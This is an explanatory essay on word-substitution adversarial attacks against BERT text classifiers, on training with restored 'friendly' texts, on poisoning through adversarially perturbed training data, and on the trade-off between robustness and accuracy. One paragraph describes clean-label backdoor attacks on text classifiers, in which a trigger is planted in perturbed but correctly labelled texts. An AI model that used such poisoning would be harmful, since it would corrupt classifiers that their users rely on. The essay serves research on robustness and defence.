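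Successful attacks often change only one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT classifiers of news stories and film-review sentences and counted how many successful attacks had changed a single word. CLARE is another attack that takes its replacements from a language model. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many of every 100 attacked texts crossed the decision boundary after two or more changes and so could give FADA a new text.

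| Attack | Texts | Attack success rate | Successes with one changed word | Usable for FADA, per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | News | 65.2% | 17.0% | 54 |
| TextFooler | Film reviews | 72.4% | 49.2% | 37 |
| BAE | News | 19.3% | 35.8% | 12 |
| BAE | Film reviews | 41.3% | 66.6% | 14 |
| CLARE | News | 84.4% | 38.6% | 52 |
| CLARE | Film reviews | 90.0% | 66.2% | 30 |

The film-review sentences are the closer match to Zhu and colleagues' SST-2 texts. With TextFooler, about 36% of them crossed the decision boundary after one change and another 28% never crossed it. FADA would return most of the sentences unaltered, so a model trained only on its output would train largely on clean text.

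These rates may not carry over exactly to Zhu and colleagues' data. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues attacked test texts, whereas FADA attacks training texts, which a classifier usually labels correctly with more confidence. They also counted an attack as successful only if the altered sentence scored above 0.8 for similarity to the original, which probably favours small changes.

Zhu and colleagues limited attacks to changing 15% of the words in their SST-2 tests, but they do not say whether this limit also applied when they generated training texts. If it did, an attack could change only two words in an average sentence, and the friendly version would differ from the original by one word at most. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler, without such a limit, changed 16.9% of the words in SST-2 texts, or about three in an average sentence.

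Greedy attacks also miss many single-word changes that cross the decision boundary. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues designed SP-Attack to change exactly one word. It first uses the classifier's gradients to estimate which words in the vocabulary can change the most predictions, then tries the top 50 at every position in a text. It fooled the classifier on 82.7% of the news stories and 93.5% of the film-review sentences.

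SP-Attack can replace a word with one that isn't a synonym, as long as the altered sentence passes the similarity test. Under those rules, most of the original texts were already one substitution away from crossing the decision boundary. Being one word from the boundary therefore distinguishes a friendly text from a clean one only if the permitted replacements are specified.

### How near the restored text is

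Zhu and colleagues say friendly texts are close to the boundary, but they report no distances or class probabilities for them. Meng and Wattenhofer report both for six attacked texts, including two used earlier to show how text moves in jumps. Undoing the last replacement in each text would give the following results.

| Words replaced, in order | Distance of original text | Distance after restoring the last word | Probability of correct class after restoring |
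|---|---|---|---|
| "boredom", "save", "unfortunately" | 0.80 | 0.25 | 62.62% |
| "great", "definitely" | 1.56 | 0.01 | 50.12% |
| "bet", "ready" | 2.65 | 0.34 | 68.03% |
| "tedious" | 2.45 | 2.45 | 99.42% |
| "slammer" | 2.64 | 2.64 | 99.77% |
| "killer" | 1.59 | 1.59 | 98.20% |

In the three texts that needed several replacements, restoring the last word would leave a version much nearer to the boundary than the original. In the other three, it would bring back the original, which the classifier labels with near certainty. These are illustrations from an older type of network, so they are weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs with BERT.

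An attack that changes several words can also end with a large jump. If the probability of the correct class goes from 0.97 to 0.90 and then to 0.20, FADA keeps the text at 0.90. The gap between the two class scores there is 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the friendly review at 0.58, and the loss is only 0.11. The source model still classifies this text confidently, although one more substitution would move it across the boundary.

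TextFooler may already have tried a synonym that brings the text closer to the boundary without crossing it, since it tests every permitted synonym at each position. In this example, one synonym might have lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.55 while another lowered it to 0.20. The attack selects the one that crosses the boundary, and FADA then restores the original word, which returns the probability to 0.90. A program that saved the lowest-scoring candidate still on the correct side would get a text at 0.55 without any further queries.

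When an attack fails, the text has not crossed the decision boundary, so no word needs to be restored. TextFooler's published algorithm returns no text in that case, so FADA would use the original text. But FADA checks only whether a word has changed, so if an attack returned its last unsuccessful attempt, FADA would restore a word in a text that might still be far from the boundary.

A greedy search can also leave unnecessary substitutions in a friendly text. In the invented review, replacing just "touching" and "satisfying" might lower the probability to 0.47 and cross the boundary. But TextFooler replaces "brilliant" first, so its friendly text would contain two substitutions instead of one, which makes a change in meaning more likely.

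Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic search with a simpler greedy one on film reviews. The genetic search succeeded on 97% of texts and changed 14.7% of the words on average, while the greedy search succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Their greedy search chose positions partly at random, so it was probably weaker than the one in TextFooler.

Greedy search has some theoretical support. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reports a proof that a greedy attack on two older types of text classifier, convolutional and recurrent networks, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of its objective. This guarantee concerns how strongly the attack affects the classifier, and does not ensure that the attack crosses the decision boundary at the nearest point.

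### Approaching from the wrong side

Some attackers can see only the predicted class, not the probabilities that would show whether a replacement has moved the text closer to the decision boundary. They can instead start with a text that has already crossed the boundary and work back towards the original.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, replace up to 30% of a text's words with random synonyms, stopping when the prediction changes. They then test whether the text stays misclassified when each original word is restored on its own. They restore the words that pass this test one after another, starting with the one that makes the text most similar to the original. If a restoration makes the prediction correct again, they undo it and stop.

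The rejected version, with the last word restored, is a friendly text in Zhu and colleagues' sense. FADA would keep it, while the attack keeps the version from before that word was restored. Maheshwary and colleagues then use a genetic search to make their misclassified text more similar to the original.

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same kind of random crossing but works with a single text and adjusts it through word embeddings. It records the difference between the embeddings of each original word and its substitute. Its objective rewards similarity in meaning between the original and altered texts and penalises large embedding differences and the number of changed words.

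At each step, TextHoaxer adds a small random change to these differences and converts the result back into words by choosing the synonym with the nearest embedding at each position. It makes the largest changes first and stops as soon as the text is misclassified. It then compares how similar the new and previous versions are to the original, and uses the result to choose which way to adjust the differences. Finally, it returns the misclassified text it found that is most similar to the original.

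With a limit of 1,000 queries against BERT on film-review sentences, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words, compared with 14.5% for Maheshwary and colleagues' attack. Neither method has access to the classifier's scores, so both measure progress by similarity to the original. They treat a text with a correct-class probability of 0.05 the same as one with 0.49, since both are misclassified, and the final text may therefore still be well past the boundary.

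### Estimating the boundary at every step

Meng and Wattenhofer's attack starts with correctly classified text and uses the classifier's internals to choose each replacement. It first selects the word whose removal would most reduce the probability of the correct class. It then uses DeepFool, an algorithm originally developed for images, to approximate the point on the decision boundary nearest to the text's internal vector. For each synonym of the selected word, the attack calculates how far the replacement would move the vector in the direction of that point.

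Suppose the nearest boundary point is 2 units straight ahead of the vector. One synonym would move the vector 1.2 units forward and 0.3 sideways, and another would move it 0.8 forward and 2 sideways. The attack chooses the first because it moves the vector farther towards the boundary, even though the second moves it farther overall. After replacing the word, the attack estimates the nearest boundary point again, since the boundary is curved and a different part of it may now be closest.

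Meng and Wattenhofer compared their attack, which follows an estimated direction to the decision boundary, with PWWS, a greedy attack guided by class probabilities. Against a recurrent network classifying film reviews, their attack changed 2.97% of the words and succeeded on 99.09% of texts, while PWWS changed 3.79% and succeeded on 84.09%. But against a convolutional network classifying news stories, their attack changed more words than PWWS (16.33% against 10.01%) for about the same success rate.

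The attack changes one word at a time, never changes the same word twice and stops as soon as the text crosses the boundary, so restoring the last word always returns the text to its original side. The attack also measures the text's distance from the boundary before each replacement, and a researcher could use those measurements to discard friendly texts that are still far from it. This requires access to the source model's internals, which someone generating training data normally has.

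## Training only on crossed or only on uncrossed text

Zhu and colleagues proposed FADA after training two classifiers on SST-2, one only on crossed texts and the other only on the same texts with the last changed word restored. Both learned their training texts almost perfectly, but clean accuracy was about 15% for the classifier trained on crossed texts and about 93% for the other.

### The SST-2 experiment

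Every altered sentence kept its original label. The researchers undid the attack one word at a time to find out when clean accuracy recovered. As soon as they restored the last changed word, clean accuracy matched that of a model trained on the original sentences.

They report these results in a single plot, without saying how many sentences the attack altered or whether they repeated the training.

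The 15% figure is much worse than guessing. SST-2 has two classes of roughly equal size, so a classifier that guessed at random would label about 436 of the 872 test sentences correctly, and almost never fewer than 390. The model trained on crossed texts labeled about 131 correctly. Swapping its two labels would make it about 85% accurate, so it had learned to tell positive sentences from negative ones, but with the labels reversed.

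### How crossed text can teach the reverse

The likely explanation has three steps:

1. A crossed text contains cues that the source model associates with the wrong class.
2. The text keeps its original label, so a new model learns to associate those cues with the opposite class from the one they usually indicate.
3. Clean texts contain the same cues in their usual places, so the new model misclassifies them.

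For example, suppose a classifier takes two numbers as input for each sentence, a meaning cue and a cue for its exact wording. Positive sentences have a meaning cue of 1 and a wording cue of 3, and negative sentences have −1 and −3. The source model adds the two cues and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. A synonym attack changes only the wording. It lowers a positive sentence's wording cue from 3 to −1.2, which brings the total to −0.2, just across the boundary. It does the reverse to negative sentences.

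A new linear classifier trained on the crossed sentences by gradient descent, with both weights starting at zero, learns weights for the two cues in the ratio 1 to −1.2. With those weights, a crossed positive sentence scores 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 and is classified correctly, but a clean positive sentence scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 and is misclassified. The classifier fits all its training data but misclassifies every clean sentence.

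Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found the same pattern in images. They attacked every training image in CIFAR-10 with 250 steps of PGD, allowing changes of up to 8/255, and kept the original labels. A new network trained on these images fitted 99.99% of them but was only 6.25% accurate on clean test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 94.56% after ordinary training. It was only 6.16% accurate on the clean versions of its own training images.

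Several of their other experiments test the explanation more directly. Random noise of the same maximum size left clean accuracy at 90.52%, so altering the images was not enough to cause the collapse. They then relabeled the attacked images with the source model's wrong predictions. Clean accuracy rose to 75.69% with the model's class probabilities as labels, and to 78.98% with only its top class. The attacked images therefore contained considerable information about the classes, which the original labels had contradicted.

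Labels from a source model could also help by revealing where its decision boundary lies, regardless of what the images show. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 source model label photographs of house numbers. A network trained on these photographs and labels was only 30.19% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the content of the attacked images mattered.

They also used an attack that pushed images of each class towards one fixed wrong class. If the attack pushed dogs towards "cat", for example, a network trained on the perturbed images with "dog" labels misclassified clean cats as dogs. In another test they used the source model's labels but removed every image that had started as a cat. The network still learned to recognise clean cats from images of another class that the attack had pushed into "cat".

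On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, training on attacked images reduced clean accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63% when the attack could end in any wrong class, and to 1.45% when each class had a fixed target. Fowl and colleagues suggest that attacks without a fixed target push most images into a few classes, so the altered features are only weakly related to the original label. SST-2 has only two classes, so every successful attack has a fixed target.

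*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) applies the same idea to text. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a trigger in some of the training texts so that the trained classifier predicts a chosen class whenever the trigger appears. Attackers often change the labels of those texts too, but a person checking the data might notice. The paper instead keeps the correct labels and plants the trigger in texts that have been perturbed across a source model's boundary, because training on such texts affects the classifier much as training on flipped labels does.

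### Features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a formal account of these cues. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\geq\rho \quad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

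It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the invented example, the wording cue is non-robust because the attack can change it from 3 to −1.2, while the meaning cue is robust because replacing words with synonyms doesn't change it.

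To find out whether non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a source model assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it with that class. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, but models trained on it were 63.3% accurate on clean images when the new classes were random. They were 43.7% accurate when all images from the same original class got the same new class, so that the robust features consistently indicated the wrong class. Fowl and colleagues' most harmful images are much the same but have their original labels.

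If non-robust features cause the collapse, a source model that relies on them less should produce images that are less harmful to train on. Fowl and colleagues tested this with an adversarially trained source model. A new network trained on the attacked images was 81.79% accurate on clean ones.

Non-robust features can be individually weak and still reverse a classifier's predictions. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, analysed a case with one strong feature, which averages 1 for the positive class, and d weak features, which each average a small number η. The averages for the negative class are −1 and −η, and every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attack of size 2η turns the weak averages from η into −η. The best classifier for the attacked data then has a clean accuracy of

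$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With η = 0.01 and 30,000 weak features, this is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, while the best classifier for clean data is 97.7% accurate. Accuracy drops below 50% once there are more than 10,000 weak features. The similarity to the SST-2 result comes only from the choice of 30,000, but the formula shows how a classifier can do worse than chance without any single feature being very informative.

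Simple models like this one can also be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that, in another simple two-class problem, a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate on clean data after training on data perturbed by an arbitrarily strong attacker, even though nearly all of the training data may be on the wrong side of the boundary. Training on crossed data therefore does not always make accuracy collapse, although the paper notes that this result does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

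Researchers still disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that these features become largely useless in self-supervised learning, where a network learns without human labels, and concluded that they are shortcuts specific to one way of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by explaining that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces interference.

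The explanation of the SST-2 result requires only that the source model and the new model rely on similar cues, which is likely when both are classifiers trained for the same task.

### Why uncrossed text might be harmless

Zhu and colleagues attribute the second model's 93% accuracy to training on texts that had not crossed the decision boundary. They do not explain why this should protect accuracy, but one argument follows from how they made the texts.

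The source model classifies every successfully restored text correctly, so at least one classifier fits the whole restored training set and also does well on clean text. The source model misclassifies every crossed text, so a new model trained on those texts has to learn something different. With only two classes, one solution is the source model with its labels swapped, which fits every crossed text. If the source model is 92.4% accurate on clean sentences, like Zhu and colleagues' undefended BERT classifier, the swapped version is 7.6% accurate. The observed accuracies, about 93% after training on restored texts and 15% after training on crossed texts, are close to these two figures.

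But training may not find the accurate solution. In the invented example, suppose that restoring the last word raises the wording cue from −1.2 to −0.8. The source model's total is now 0.2, so it classifies the sentence correctly again. A new linear classifier trained on such sentences, starting from zero weights, weights the cues in the ratio 1 to −0.8. It scores a restored positive sentence at 1.64 and a clean one at 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. It classifies every restored sentence correctly, with a wider margin than the source model, but misclassifies every clean sentence.

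Tao and colleagues showed a similar effect with real images. Besides attacking CIFAR-10 images, they made "hypocritical" perturbations, which lower the source model's loss on the correct class, making the images easier for it to classify correctly than the originals. They then trained new networks on each altered dataset with the original labels.

| Change to the training images | Clean accuracy |
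|---|---|
| None | 94.62% |
| Towards the correct class, different for each image | 61.35% |
| Towards the correct class, the same for all images in a class | 13.58% |
| Towards a wrong class, different for each image | 15.70% |
| Towards a wrong class, the same for all images in a class | 9.40% |
| A random pattern for each class | 10.12% |

Moving images away from the boundary, deeper into their own class, still lowered accuracy by 33 points. When all images in a class received the same helpful change, the network did little better than guessing. During training, it could identify the class from the added pattern without learning other features, but clean test images lack that pattern.

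Other methods that avoid pushing images towards a wrong class have similar effects. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced noise designed to minimise the training loss, leaving a network little to learn from the images. Fowl and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 19.85% after training on such images. But the harm varies with the source model. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues made helpful perturbations with a source model that had received mild adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.23% to 75.92%.

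Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, changed one word in each SST-2 sentence to lower a classifier's loss, and models trained on the altered sentences learned little that helped on clean ones. In positive sentences, the five most common substitutes made up 87% of all substitutes, and in negative sentences they made up 60%, so models could predict the label from the substitutes.

Li, Liu and Gao then found that simple symbols work too, such as an exclamation mark at the end of positive reviews and an at sign at the end of negative ones. BERT quickly learned to rely on the symbols, and its loss fell so low that it almost stopped updating. In a news dataset, they added a symbol only to stories about world affairs. The trained classifier was 93% accurate on the other topics but labelled only 1.5% of world stories correctly when they appeared without the symbol.

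These changes make the correct label easier for the source model to predict, while friendly texts make it harder, so they are not a direct test of FADA. They do show that a new model can fail even when the source model classifies every training example correctly. They also help interpret the 15% result from crossed texts. A classifier that relied only on symbols missing from the test sentences would score about 50% on a balanced two-class task, so 15% suggests that the classifier learned reversed cues, not just a shortcut.

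Large jumps between substitutions may have helped the restored texts. Suppose the last substitution in the invented example lowered the wording cue from 1.5 to −1.2. Undoing that substitution gives a restored sentence that still has the usual sign on both cues. A classifier trained on such sentences has weights in the ratio 1 to 1.5 and scores clean positive sentences at 5.5. In this example, restored sentences are safer to train on when they are well inside their class than when they are right beside the boundary. BERT differs from this linear classifier in many ways, including its pretraining on a large body of general text, but the example shows that closeness to the boundary could be a risk rather than an advantage.

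### How far the examples cross

Fowl and colleagues' images are an imperfect comparison for crossed text. Their attack took 250 steps regardless of when the source model first erred, whereas a word-substitution attack usually stops at the first wrong prediction. Weaker image attacks did much less harm:

| Attack used to make the training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 76.35% |
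| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% |
| PGD, 250 steps, half the maximum change | 40.14% |

Fowl and colleagues do not report how many images each attack moved across the boundary, or how far. The weaker attacks may have done less harm because they moved fewer images across or moved them less far. The table is therefore not evidence that barely crossing the boundary does as much harm as crossing it by a long way.

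This makes the collapse on SST-2 harder to explain from the image results alone. One possible reason is that text changes in discrete steps, so the final substitution can move a sentence well past the boundary. Another is that SST-2 has only two classes, so all the crossed texts train the model to reverse the same pair of labels. A third is that some substitutions may have changed a sentence's meaning, making its original label wrong. Zhu and colleagues could have distinguished between these possibilities by reporting the source model's class probabilities and having people relabel a sample of the crossed texts.

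### Mixing in clean data

The collapse largely disappears when the training set also contains clean examples. Fowl and colleagues replaced part of their attacked CIFAR-10 training set with clean images, then compared training on this mixture with training on the clean images alone.

| Clean share of the training set | Trained on the clean images alone | Trained on the clean and attacked images |
|---|---|---|
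| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The invented example suggests why. A classifier that reverses the wording cue fits crossed sentences but gets clean ones wrong, so it can't fit a training set that includes both. A classifier that relies only on meaning fits the whole set, because the meaning cue is 1 for both clean and crossed positive sentences. More generally, any model that fits the whole mixture must get the clean training examples right, so it is likely to do well on clean test examples too. A large network can also learn to treat the attacked examples as a separate group.

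Adding the attacked half of the training set to the clean half lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.28 points. On ImageNet, the same addition lowered accuracy from 62.79% to 61.20%.

Li, Liu and Gao found a similar pattern in text with their label-revealing symbols. Starting from a clean 5% of the SST-2 training set, adding the other 95% raised accuracy by one point if the added sentences contained the symbols and by six if they didn't. ADA normally mixes crossed texts with the original training set, which may explain why its clean accuracy on SST-2 is only 0.2 points lower than that of ordinary training.

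Clean data from other datasets may not help as much. *TextCloak* (2026) rewrites text so that language models gain little from training on it. Mixing science and medical questions protected this way with clean questions from similar datasets barely restored performance. A model can fit clean questions from another dataset without doing well on clean versions of the protected ones, which may be why the result differs from Fowl and colleagues'.

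Adversarial training also undoes most of the damage, even without clean data. Tao and colleagues proved that a model's error rate on clean data cannot exceed its worst-case error rate around the altered data, if the permitted radius is at least as large as the original alteration. This is because each clean image lies within that radius of its altered version, so a model that classifies every point within the radius correctly also classifies the clean image correctly. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 15.70% to 84.18% when the training images had been attacked, and from 61.35% to 86.74% when they had helpful perturbations.

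### Clean text in the restored set

Mixing is another possible explanation for the 93% result. In Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues' tests on film-review sentences, TextFooler changed only one word about half the time. If Zhu and colleagues' attack did the same, about half of the restored texts were the original, clean text.

The second model's accuracy could have come mostly from unaltered sentences, with the friendly texts adding little. Even a much smaller share of unaltered sentences could have been enough, since in Li, Liu and Gao's experiment a model trained on 5% of the clean SST-2 sentences was only about six points less accurate than one trained on all of them.

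The crossed training set probably contained very few clean sentences. If Zhu and colleagues had included many sentences left unchanged by failed attacks, the first model would probably have learned from them and scored far above 15%. Restoring the last word may therefore have both moved texts back across the boundary and turned many of them into clean text. Training only on restored texts that still differ from the originals would separate the two effects.

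### Missing controls

Zhu and colleagues write that the only geometric difference between the two training sets is whether the texts have crossed the decision boundary. But the restored texts also have one fewer changed word, because restoring them undoes the substitution that changed the source model's prediction. A fairer comparison would keep the number of changed words equal.

The invented review discussed earlier had three words replaced. Restoring "satisfying" corrects the classifier's prediction, while restoring "brilliant" instead leaves it wrong. Both versions still have two substitutions, so training one model on reviews like the first and another on reviews like the second would test the effect of crossing the boundary without changing the number of altered words.

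Testing whether closeness to the boundary matters requires a separate control. Researchers could replace words with random synonyms, keep only texts that the source model still classifies correctly, and match the number of changes to those in the friendly texts. Most of these texts would probably lie farther from the boundary. If a model trained on them also reached about 93% on clean sentences, closeness would have made no difference to clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues did not run this control, so their experiment shows only that their restored texts did not reduce accuracy, not that closeness had an effect.

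## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

FADA is meant to make a classifier more robust without making it less accurate on ordinary text. Image researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether any method can do this. Language researchers at first saw little conflict between robustness and accuracy, because small perturbations of word embeddings made their classifiers more accurate. Researchers have since found a trade-off in text too, in experiments with larger perturbations.

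### Two sources of error under attack

An attacked example can end up misclassified for two reasons. Either the classifier was already wrong about the original, or it was right and the perturbation changed its prediction. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of examples in the first group the natural error and the share in the second the boundary error, since those examples lie within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. The two add up to the robust error:

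$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

In the invented test of 1,000 texts described earlier, the classifier got 80 wrong before the attack and another 590 after it. Its natural error is 8%, its boundary error is at least 59%, and its robust error is at least 67%. The last two figures are minimums because an attack can miss perturbations that would have worked.

Whether both parts of this sum can be zero depends on the data, so the sum alone does not imply a trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which they can't both be zero. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips as wide as the largest permitted perturbation and label the strips alternately negative and positive. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, there are ten strips, and an attacker can push any point to the edge of a strip with the other label.

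| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true labels everywhere | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Negative in the first strip, positive elsewhere | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Always positive | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Compared with always answering "positive", classifying the first strip correctly lowers natural error by 10 points but creates a boundary that exposes two strips to attack.

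TRADES, the training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues built on this split, has one loss term for each kind of error:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\leq\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here Y is +1 or −1, f(X) is a score whose sign gives the prediction, and φ is a loss that shrinks as its input grows. The first term rewards correct answers on clean examples. The second rewards giving the same answer to the clean and perturbed versions, even if that answer is wrong. A small λ gives this agreement more weight, which in the strip example leads to the classifier that always answers "positive".

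### A task that forces a trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. Its weak features average η for one class and −η for the other, as in the case Tao and colleagues analysed, but its single strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time.

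Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but averaging them cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change η from 0.03 to −0.03, and this classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

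Combining the features does not solve the problem. After the attack, a positive example usually has a positive strong feature and weak features that look negative. A clean negative example whose strong feature is wrong looks the same. A classifier must follow the strong feature in such cases to be robust, but the weak ones to be accurate on clean data. The features conflict in 5% of clean examples, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and the classifier follows it in at most a fifth of those cases, so its accuracy is at most 19%.

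In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p at 0.95, lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 96% raises this limit from 19% to 76%.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on varying numbers of real images. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As the number of images grew, the benefit shrank, and then adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

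### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and proved that for such data there is always a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations up to size r.

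Their classifier measures how far an input is from the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose r is 1, so an example of class A is at distance 0 from class A and at least 2 from class B. If an attacker moves it by 0.9, it is at most 0.9 from class A and at least 1.1 from class B, so the prediction stays the same.

In CIFAR-10, attacks usually change each colour value by at most 0.031 of the brightness range, so the classes need to be at least 0.062 apart. The closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. The classes in three other image datasets were also far enough apart, though in two of them only after the researchers excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the attack has to be at least as large as the gap between the two classes' averages.

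The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 99.84% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 training images and 83.51% accurate on clean test images, compared with 93.81% on the test images after ordinary training. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. They concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods that generalise poorly, and tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%.

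*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) supports this diagnosis and stresses the amount of training data. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image classifiers with ordinary ones and found that recent robust models have come closer to ordinary accuracy but still fall substantially short, especially on harder datasets.

Recent theory has not settled the dispute. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow the classifier to be any division of the space into two classes. They prove that the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they do not assume that the classes are separated, only that the balance between them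 changes steadily across the boundary. But their guarantee for finite data requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and exceeds 10¹⁵ for an ε of 0.1 in only ten dimensions.

Morris and colleagues attribute earlier impossibility results to classifiers that were too simple, but that explanation does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which covers every classifier. The theorem's task falls outside the new result because its strong feature takes only two values, so the data have no smooth density. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives another case of unavoidable loss, proving that adversarial training can lower a simplified transformer's clean accuracy by a fixed amount on Gaussian classes, even with unlimited data.

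### Text classes can be one word apart

Yang and colleagues measured only images, and their argument is hard to apply to text. "A good film" and "a bad film" have opposite labels but differ by one word. A classifier that kept its prediction after any one-word change would give both the same label.

Restricting the attacker to near-synonyms helps, but the classes are still not separated if originals with different labels can be altered into the same text. Suppose a synonym list allows "passable" to replace both "decent" and "mediocre". An attacker can then turn both a positive review, "a decent film", and a negative one, "a mediocre film", into "a passable film", and any label the classifier gives that text will be wrong for one of the two reviews.

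Separation in embedding distance depends on the model as well as the data, whereas pixel distances between images stay fixed during training. When Miyato and colleagues trained a classifier of film reviews in the ordinary way, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because the network had first learned to predict words in context, where the two are often interchangeable. After adversarial training, "bad" was only the 19th-nearest, so training had moved apart two words that can reverse a review's meaning when swapped.

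### Gains from small embedding perturbations

In the same experiments, adversarial training reduced the error rate on IMDb from 7.39% to 6.21%, and a variant called virtual adversarial training reduced it to 5.91%. The variant penalises any change in the model's prediction and therefore needs no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could also use unlabelled reviews. But on a smaller dataset of review sentences, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%.

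Zhu, Cheng and colleagues extended the approach to BERT and similar models in *FreeLB* (2019). FreeLB takes several PGD steps on the embeddings, averages the parameter gradients from all of them and updates the model once. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. On SST-2, one of the nine, accuracy rose only from 93.5% to 93.6%. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues noted the contrast with images, where adversarial training had reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as much as 10%. They perturbed embeddings partly because they saw no reliable way, without human checks, to replace words and keep a text's label the same.

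Better accuracy did not always mean better robustness. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared small embedding perturbations with A2T, a method that trains on word substitutions regenerated against the model. These are their results for short film-review texts:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success rate |
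|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27% | 82.1% |
| PGD on embeddings | 86.59% | 87.8% |
| Word substitutions (A2T) | 83.58% | 77.9% |

Training on embedding perturbations made the classifier more accurate but easier for TextFooler to fool, while training on word substitutions had the opposite effects. The pattern varied by attack and dataset. On the short texts, for example, the model trained on embedding perturbations withstood A2T's own attack better than any other model. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that training on substitutions lowers accuracy partly because some of the altered texts no longer match their labels. If so, that part of the loss is not caused by robustness itself.

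### Larger perturbations on SST-2

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, suspected that the early methods had avoided a trade-off only because their perturbations were small. They trained BERT on SST-2 with PGD and FreeLB, increasing the step size with each run. Robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, until the perturbations were so large that training did not converge. PGD reached higher robustness than FreeLB but lost much more clean accuracy, and its training stopped converging at a smaller step size.

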